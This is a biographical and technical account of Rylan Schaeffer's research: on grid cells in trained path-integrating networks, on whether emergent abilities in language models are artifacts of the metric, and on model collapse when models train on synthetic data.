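# Rylan Schaeffer: his career from computational neuroscience to the evaluation and scaling of language models

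## Education and research on grid cells, to 2023

Rylan Schaeffer is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to measure and predict the abilities of large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. He is best known as lead author of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2023.

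Schaeffer changed direction several times before entering neuroscience, and later moved to language models. The career summary on his website lists two bachelor's degrees, in computer science engineering and in statistics, from the University of California, Davis, where he studied from 2011 to 2016. He then spent eleven months applying for jobs without success. During that time, he recalled in *Stanford Knight-Hennessy Scholars Application* (2020), a scholarship application he put online, he taught himself about neural networks (programs of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training on examples) and wrote a blog explaining recent papers. In the summer of 2017, as an intern at Thermo Fisher Scientific, he built a network for DNA sequencing that outperformed the company's standard algorithm and earned him a patent.

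Schaeffer then spent a year at University College London, taking a master's degree in cognitive neuroscience. He worked with Stephen Fleming on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, and helped to start a journal club on artificial intelligence. One of the club's speakers referred him to Uber, where he forecast time series and looked for anomalies in them from autumn 2018 to autumn 2019. He left because he thought the problems "weren't fundamental". From autumn 2019 he took a master's in engineering at Harvard while doing research at MIT with the theoretical neuroscientist Ila Fiete. Mikail Khona of MIT's physics department was also an author of their first NeurIPS paper, which Schaeffer dates to 2020 in *Publications*. They trained networks on a decision task for mice and then worked out how the networks solved it.

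An undated speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, describes Schaeffer as an incoming Stanford doctoral student who was interning at Google DeepMind and doing research at MIT. Stanford called him a second-year student in May 2023, so he began the doctorate, in computer science, in 2021, and the internship was probably shortly before that. At Stanford he kept working with Fiete and Khona, and their work led to a long public argument.

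### Grid cells and the path-integration claim

The argument concerned two kinds of neuron that help mammals know where they are. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at one or a few particular locations. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations, which form a triangular lattice covering the space the animal explores. Most of the literature calls the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing increases by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

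A grid cell fires at many points on a regular lattice, so its activity alone cannot show which of those points the animal is at. The combined activity of several modules with different spacings can. Theorists have long connected this arrangement with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

Starting in 2018, several groups tried to explain grid cells by training artificial networks to path-integrate and checking whether grid cells emerged. If they did so without being built in, that would suggest path integration was the reason they evolved. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found square lattices in such networks, and Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal ones. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023)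 judged that neither result matched the brain well. They presented a simpler network with very regular hexagonal units, and a theory, first published in 2019, of why the lattices form. They write in their summary that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

### Eleven thousand networks

In their 2022 NeurIPS paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete set out to count how often networks trained on path integration contain grid cells.

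They followed the earlier groups' set-up. The simulated animal moves along random paths in a square arena 2.2 metres on a side. A recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other and so carry information from step to step, receives the starting position and then only the velocity at each moment. Training adjusts the connections until the network's output matches the true position. The training target can encode position as a pair of coordinates or as the activity of a population of output units, each of which should be active around its own spot in the arena. Earlier authors had equated such units with place cells.

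Schaeffer and his co-authors counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was under 10 cm. To look for grid cells, they mapped each internal unit's average activity across the arena and scored how well the map matched itself when rotated by 60 degrees. If even one unit scored above a threshold, they counted the network as possibly having grid cells. The test is lenient because a map with a single triangular blob and no repeating lattice can also score well.

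They then trained over 11,000 networks with different hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training. These included four network architectures, four activation functions, three training algorithms, five kinds of target, and various target signal widths and random seeds. Most of the networks learned to path-integrate. When Schaeffer and colleagues announced the paper, they said that fewer than 10 percent of those had even possible grid-like units. The percentage is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on which settings one samples. But they had concentrated their search around settings that earlier papers had used to obtain grid cells, which should have favored the claim they were testing.

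Whether a network developed grid-like units depended on its training target. Networks trained on coordinates or on bell-shaped (Gaussian) bumps never developed them; grid-like units required a target called a difference of softmaxes. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Here it produces a bump of activity around a location, and subtracting a second, wider bump leaves a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression. Earlier papers had described their target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared.

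The explanation lies in the waves that make up the target. Any map of activity over the arena is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies k. For a central bump of height α_E and width σ_E minus a surround of height α_I and width σ_I, the strength of each wave in one dimension is

f̃(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

Without a surround (α_I = 0), the strongest wave has k = 0, which is a flat map with no pattern. With a surround in the right proportion, the strongest wave has a frequency above zero, and a repeating pattern can grow during training. In the simplified model that Sorscher and colleagues analysed, the activity map g of one internal unit changes during training roughly as dg/dt = Σg − λg, where λ is a constant and the matrix Σ holds the similarity of the target code at every pair of positions. The patterns that Σ amplifies most outgrow the others. In two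 dimensions, the strongest waves of a centre-surround target all have the same frequency but run in every direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative favours combinations of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

This derivation obtains the lattice from the target and the requirement that activity be nonnegative, without using velocity. Sorscher and colleagues themselves obtained hexagonal units in a feedforward network that did no path integration.

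A network trained this way should also have one lattice spacing, because the target has one ring and the target's width fixes the ring's radius. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that nearly every network trained on the softmax target had a single cluster of spacings, whereas an animal has several modules. The spacing increased steadily with the width the modeller chose. When they pooled networks with gradually increasing widths to imitate modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the brain's value of about 1.4. Because the modeller's choice of width sets the spacing, a model of this kind cannot predict the spacing of real grid cells.

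Width also had a less regular effect. A target 12 cm wide worked well, but grid-like units were much rarer at 11 or 13 cm. The wave argument explains some dependence on width, because only certain waves fit into a box of a given size and the ring must have a suitable radius, but it does not explain so sudden a drop. It gives a necessary condition, and most networks that met it still failed. In one dense search inside the permitted region, using differences of Gaussians scaled to resemble the softmax target, one run out of 1,086 outscored the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

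Real place cells differ greatly from the training target that produced grid cells. They have no suppressed surround, many fire in several places, and their firing fields vary in size. Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore kept the settings that had best produced grid cells but gave each output unit several fields of different widths. Position error stayed as low as before, but the networks no longer developed grid cells.

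They drew a broader conclusion from this, the "no free lunch" of the title. Many training objectives can have the same solution, so a network's resemblance to the brain does not show what the brain is optimising. One objective can also have many solutions, so a network trained on the right objective may still not reach the brain's solution. They thought it highly improbable that path-integrating networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had known of them.

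### The dispute with Sorscher and colleagues

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied to the 2022 paper that November with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), the reply made four objections: the 2022 paper insinuated hidden fine-tuning; the unified theory already covered its results; Gaussian targets do produce lattices under suitable settings, for which Sorscher and colleagues released new code; and the softmax target is not fragile.

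In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues changed their complaint about fine-tuning. They granted that all deep learning needs tuned hyperparameters, but objected to choosing a target because it yields grids and then presenting the result as a story about path integration. They also pointed out that the 2023 article doesn't mention the target in its highlights, summary or introduction. This is true but a little harsh, because the article's "In brief" paragraph, on the opening page, calls centre-surround outputs essential, and the main text shows what happens without them.

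The two sides hardly differ on whether the theory anticipated the findings about targets. If it did, the theory also makes the target decisive, which was the point of the 2022 paper. They disagree about how well the theory describes real training. Schaeffer and colleagues called it "occasionally suggestive", because networks that met its conditions often had no grids. They also reported that forbidding negative activity, which should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones, raised both hexagonal and square scores in the same networks, and raised the square scores more.

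The dispute over Gaussian targets centred on newly released code, which did produce lattices, though square ones. It used a more elaborate architecture with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units of one layer during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm, the lattices disappeared. Neither the high dropout nor the choice of algorithm had improved the network's ability to track position. In the simpler networks of the earlier papers, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm and found no more grid-like structure than filtered random noise would produce.

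The two groups contradict each other on fragility. Sorscher and colleagues showed stable results for widths between 11 and 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues called that range too narrow and repeated their own sweep from 8 to 20 cm, using networks of 4,096 units, as Sorscher's group had, instead of 1,024. The results were still sensitive to width. But Schaeffer and colleagues had first reported the drop in the same 11 to 13 cm range, so the width of the range does not explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters less than the exchange suggests, since a brain could simply use the width that works.

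The assumption of a surround is more serious, because it is a claim about biology that recordings can test. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used 320 recording sessions to examine whether place cells as a population represent all parts of a space alike, as the theory requires, and concluded that this was unlikely. They also found no centre-surround shape in the firing of individual cells or in published measurements of the cells' voltage below the firing threshold.

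The remaining evidence for the trained networks came from Aran Nayebi and colleagues, who in 2021 used the activity of such networks to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice's recordings could. This is strange, because the networks had few grid cells, one module and unrealistic targets. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested in 2022 that the method, linear regression, favors networks whose activity varies along many independent directions, because these give the regression more ways to fit the recordings. Across the published networks, the score did rise with the number of such directions, though the three called this evidence weak at the time. Two other groups soon found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing, so a high score is a doubtful sign that a network works as the brain does.

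Other results from Sorscher and colleagues still stand despite the criticism of the training target. Their trained networks stored position in stable activity patterns arranged like the surface of a torus. Recordings from real grid cells show the same structure, and nobody had built it into the networks by hand. This could be a correct account of how a circuit with grid cells stores and updates position, even if the training target produced the grids.

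### Grid cells without a target

One way to keep the training target from deciding the result is to train without one. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues trained a recurrent network that never outputs a position. They started from older theory, some of it Fiete's, that the grid code is good because a modest number of cells can distinguish an enormous number of positions and because the code tolerates errors.

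For each training step they drew a sequence of velocities and shuffled it many times. The shuffled paths all begin and end at the same points and often cross in between. The network's state is a vector g of non-negative activities, scaled to length one. The velocity v determines the matrix W(v) that turns one state into the next. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

The separation term sums exp(−‖g − g′‖²/2σ_g²) over pairs of states whose positions are more than σ_x apart. It is large when different places have similar codes, so minimizing it pushes those codes apart, with almost no effect once they are well separated. The path-invariance term sums ‖g − g′‖² over pairs of states whose positions are less than σ_x apart. Minimizing it pulls their codes together, so that the network represents a place the same way whatever route led there.

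The capacity term is minus the squared length of the average state. Minimising it draws all the codes towards one another, so that the training region occupies as little of the available code as possible and leaves room for places the network has not visited. This seems to conflict with the separation term. The last term, for conformal isometry, is the variance of ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖/‖v_t‖ over small steps. It is smallest when a step of a given length changes the code by the same amount in every direction.

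With these terms the network developed three modules of grid cells, and its representations held up outside the region where it had trained. The network learned without supervision in the sense that it had no position to copy, but the training procedure still used true distances to sort pairs of states into near and far. Even so, none of the four terms has the shape of a lattice, and no single width fixes the grid spacing the way the softmax target's width did.

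By 2026 theorists had largely settled on an account of grid cells that partly supports both sides of the debate. It describes grid cells as a precise code for position that also allows path integration, given that neurons are scarce and their activity cannot be negative. Path integration alone does not produce grid cells, as Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had maintained, but it does play a part. Models optimized only for an efficient code, without path integration, can produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices are rotated against each other by about 30 degrees, which experimenters do not see in animals. Adding path integration to these models aligns the lattices.

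Several aligned modules emerge as the best solution in only a few models, including the 2023 network. Like that network's separation term, these models stop rewarding distance between codes that are already distinct. They also lack a counterpart to the brain's cells that respond to both a lattice of positions and the direction of the animal's head. Mechanistic models use such cells to update the position estimate as the animal walks, while the 2023 network places the effect of velocity in a changing matrix of connections.

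## The 2023 paper on emergent abilities

Schaeffer began working with Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford, during a rotation, a trial period in a research lab. Koyejo leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab, which Stanford says studies how to measure AI systems. Brando Miranda was a doctoral student there. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda recalled a class in which the professors talked about emergent abilities and Schaeffer led the questioning. Neither student was satisfied with the answers. According to a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, the idea came to Schaeffer at a lecture, perhaps in the same class, when he noticed that many of the abilities seemed to appear only when researchers scored the models in particular ways.

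Koyejo and Miranda credit Schaeffer with the idea, and he also collected the data and ran the experiments. As in his work on grid cells, he was asking how much of a striking result comes from a choice the researcher made.

### The claim of 2022

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns to do this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. They compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and a metric, which is the rule for scoring the answers. The exact match metric gives one point for an answer identical to the expected one and zero for any other. A different metric could give the same answers partial credit.

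Pretraining has its own measure, the cross-entropy loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. This loss falls steadily as models grow, and researchers describe the fall with scaling laws, formulas fitted to data that relate a model's error or score to its size, training data or computing power. With a good scaling law, a laboratory can train small models and forecast the loss of a large one.

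Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such forecasts miss some abilities. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On an arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The claim mattered to people working on AI safety because if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

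Wei and colleagues had already considered that the metric might be responsible. They examined six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit.

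### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a small mathematical model. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N according to a scaling law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−loss(N))

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. An answer of L tokens is an exact match only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of that is about p^L.

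For a partial-credit metric they used token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p). With L = 5, the two metrics compare like this:

| Chance p of each token being right | Exact-match accuracy, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
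| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact-match accuracy hardly changes at first, then rises by 42 percentage points in the last step.

Published results show the same pattern. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Treating the answer as three independent digits, which is a simplification, gives a per-digit accuracy of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. That rise is fairly steady, given that the largest model has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the middle one.

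Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single token. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. Schaeffer and his co-authors proposed using the Brier score instead, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

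A second cause is having too few test questions. A model with p = 0.3 would get about one in 400 five-token answers exactly right, so on a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero and appear unable to do the task. Having few large models to test adds to the effect, because a gradual rise between two widely separated sizes looks like a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and his two coauthors acknowledged that the independence assumption is false. In an addition problem, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. They used p^L as an approximation and checked whether real models roughly followed it.

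### Three tests

Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested GPT-3, because OpenAI let the public query it. They asked models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but performance improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

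Berti and colleagues object that this last evidence relies on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gentle. The rise is large, but the mathematical model predicts that. The small number of language models is a more serious weakness. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and there was no model in between to test whether the improvement was gradual.

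For other model families they had to rely on published results, so they analysed BIG-Bench. If emergence belonged to a model and a task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family: the difference between the best and worst result, divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39, and two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of them. (The Stanford HAI article reports 29 metrics, 25 of them smooth, which does not match the published paper.)

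The 92 percent depends partly on how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since a common metric will account for more results of any kind. Berti and colleagues also think the paper's cutoff for the emergence score, which they give as 100, is too strict, and would accept scores of 20 or more. Their example of a clear jump, from 20 to 90 percent in the last step, scores only 8.5, so it would fail both cutoffs. The score seems to detect jumps poorly when there are few model sizes. Wei's hand-made list does not depend on the score.

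Schaeffer and his co-authors also rescored tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under the multiple-choice grade metric, and the jumps in performance disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

In the last test, Schaeffer and his coauthors tried to create emergence on purpose. To their knowledge, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models, so they trained several families of them and chose harsh metrics. A network that classified handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when it earned a point only for classifying every image in a set of up to five correctly. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gave a similar result when trained to classify handwritten characters. Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, made steadily smaller errors as they grew, yet the share of images with an error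 below a chosen cutoff jumped. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying error changes smoothly, but they don't show how many of the jumps reported in language models arose that way.

### The awards and the question of foresight

Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* that the paper won one of the two main-track awards. The conference had received 13,300 submissions. Schaeffer and Koyejo were also among the 19 authors of "DecodingTrust", which won the Outstanding Datasets and Benchmarks award for a benchmark. "DecodingTrust" tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for problems such as toxic output, bias and leaks of private information. Schaeffer, Koyejo and their co-authors found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but easier to mislead with malicious prompts, possibly because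 it follows instructions more precisely.

Schaeffer drew a broad conclusion from the mirage paper when the preprint appeared. He told Stanford HAI in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

The paper does not support that much confidence. Schaeffer and his two coauthors found smooth metrics for abilities that larger models already had. Predicting a new ability would require choosing the metric in advance and knowing how gradual gains on it translate into success at the task. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), saying that the three had not explained how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when, so in that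 sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

The published paper is also more cautious than the remark. In its limitations section, the three wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those already reported appear to be mirages. By September 2024 Schaeffer held the same view, saying in Imbue's podcast interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), "I think the jury is definitely still out", and adding that maybe one can get emergent abilities. For him the main lesson was that anyone forecasting a model's abilities has to consider the metric and the amount of test data together with how the model improves. He went on to study why benchmark scores are hard to predict.

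### Exact answers and the guessing baseline

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues add that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because when the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Miranda answered in the AIhub interview that schools give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one.

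This disagreement is mostly about what a score is for. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's sums should look at whether its answers are exactly right, but that doesn't affect the explanation of why exact-match scores jump.

Wei's point about prediction is harder to answer. He agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He also showed tasks where changing the metric did not help. On a task that involved transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, several partial-credit metrics jumped at the same model size, and the loss also had a large kink.

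Schaeffer and his co-authors had a partial answer to this, because some metrics that give partial credit are also sharp. BLEU, a common translation metric, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and multiplies the results together. If no four-word run matches, the score can be zero even when every shorter run matches. But a sharp metric cannot explain a kink in the loss.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out a problem with the Brier-score test. Lower scores are better, but a model can lower its score just by learning to spread its guesses evenly. On a question with four options, each equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, though neither knows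 anything about the question. Du and colleagues estimated the guessing baseline for the four LaMDA tasks in the mirage paper, assuming that the paper had divided the score by the number of options, and found that only the largest model beat it. If they are right, the smooth Brier-score curve hides the threshold it was supposed to remove.

Du and colleagues also trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during pretraining on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained on the two exams when the researchers used continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score measured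 against its guessing baseline.

This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always reveal steady progress. It is weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. Schaeffer and his co-authors defined emergence as both sharp and unpredictable. The change Du and colleagues found was mainly unpredictable, since nobody could extrapolate the climb from the flat part. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

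### Tests in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 the evidence supported neither side completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published that November, attributes some reported emergence to the choice of metric but lists several studies that found sharp transitions under continuous metrics.

Chance in training explains part of the conflict. A random seed sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples, and most scaling studies train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. A plot with one model per size could therefore show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The share of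 successful models mostly grew gradually with size, although the first successes appeared abruptly once the networks had enough layers or width.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the metric had created the two groups. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. They also found two groups when they reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the text, some runs scored near zero and others scored at or above the guessing level of 25 percent. A model three times as large consistently reached about that level or better. The smaller model's two groups differed mainly in whether the runs had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, a much more basic ability than the knowledge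 MMLU is meant to test.

These results can reconcile two studies that Berti and colleagues describe. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models abruptly began to memorise the biographies at a certain model size, even when the researchers measured loss. A leaderboard combines models with different designs and training data, so jumps at different sizes could blend into a gradual curve.

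Other researchers have looked for jumps within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the vocabulary a model uses. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth between behaviours during pretraining, even when the researchers compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. The same models' scores on ten common datasets were stable, so the effect depends on what one tests.

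The clearest account of what changes inside a model comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Transformers contain attention heads, which control which earlier tokens influence each prediction. The researchers studied language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten random seeds. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version immediately gained most of the ability.

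A token's probability is an exponential function of the loss, so it can rise more sharply than the loss falls. Miranda had noted that this could produce a sharp curve even for an answer one token long. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small transformer on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern, where the loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Both experiments concern jumps during training, whereas Wei and Schaeffer disagreed about jumps with model size. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average and failed less often, so an ability that individual models acquire suddenly could still become gradually more common across many seeds as models grow.

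## Synthetic data and the correction of published claims, 2024 to 2025

Language models learn from text on the web, and they write a growing share of it. Synthetic data is data that comes from a model instead of from people or measurement. In "The Curse of Recursion" (2023), and again in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that training on synthetic data would lead to model collapse, in which successive models get worse.

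They described an early and a late stage. In the early stage, rare cases disappear because a finite sample of a model's output misses some of them, so the next model cannot learn them. In the late stage, models blur different kinds of data together until their output barely resembles the original. A simple example is fitting a bell curve's mean and spread to some measurements, drawing the same number of new points from the fitted curve, fitting a new curve to those points, and repeating. Errors carry over from each fit to the next, and over many rounds the spread shrinks towards zero and the mean drifts from its true value.

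This procedure discards the real data after the first round. In *Comments on Shumailov et al.*, a note on his website, Schaeffer objected that collapse appears when researchers induce it in ways that don't match practice. "The Curse of Recursion" itself contained some evidence for this. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, keeping even 10 percent real data had slowed the decline considerably.

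### Replacing data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared two ways of training successive models on synthetic data. Under replacement, each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, it trains on the real data and the output of all earlier models. Matthias Gerstgrasser and Schaeffer shared first authorship with two others, and Koyejo and the statistician David Donoho were the senior authors.

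For the theory they borrowed a linear-regression model from Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who had already worked out what happens under replacement. Each real example has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T examples. It then relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise, to make the synthetic data for the next round. The expected squared error of the nth model, not counting the noise in the test labels, is

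replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The factor in front is the error of the first model. Under replacement the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth model's error is therefore 10 times the first model's under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation.

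The difference comes from how much weight each round's noise gets. When new data replaces the old, each model's error includes the previous model's error plus new noise at full weight. When data accumulates, the ith batch is only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Accumulation also means training on more data in each round, and Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out a comparison that controls for this. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but on as many examples as accumulation would supply, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is 2.93 after ten rounds, and it keeps growing slowly. The larger quantity of data explains most of the gap at ten rounds, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept.

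Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the data treated as real were also synthetic. In each round they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

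| Model and number of parameters | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by round 10 under replacement. Replacing the data with a growing synthetic dataset gave a loss of 2.18 at round 4, between the other two results, as the theory predicts.

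The improvement under accumulation probably came from longer training rather than from the synthetic data itself, because later models had more data and so trained for longer. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulating data for four rounds lowered the GPT-2 model's loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

Two other kinds of model gave less uniform results. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on 40,000 three-dimensional molecular structures. Over eight rounds, its loss stayed about level under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped in the first synthetic round and then rose little further. They also trained variational autoencoders, which can generate new images, on 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, these models eventually produced the same face over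 and over. Accumulation preserved much more variety, but the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses became rarer. For the faces, then, accumulation only slowed the decline, a weaker result than the one claimed in the abstract.

### A fixed data budget

When data accumulate, each model needs more computing power than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore added a third case, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample. Joshua Kazdan, of Stanford's statistics department, shared first authorship with Schaeffer.

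They first repeated the comparison of replacement and accumulation in three settings from the *Nature* paper: bell curves, kernel density estimation (a smoothing method), and language model fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the earlier paper, on about 12,500 examples per round. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings and accumulation did not, although the simplest smoothing method could still get worse very slowly.

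For a one-dimensional bell curve with n points per round, they proved that the expected variance under accumulation settles at the original variance multiplied by sin(π/√n)/(π/√n). That is 84 percent of the original with 10 points per round and 98 percent with 100. Under replacement, the variance would eventually fall to zero.

With a fixed budget, the loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This held in five settings, including regression and pretraining on TinyStories. This case is most relevant to a laboratory that cannot keep enlarging its training runs. The evidence is experimental, and Schaeffer and Kazdan acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had proved the loss stays bounded.

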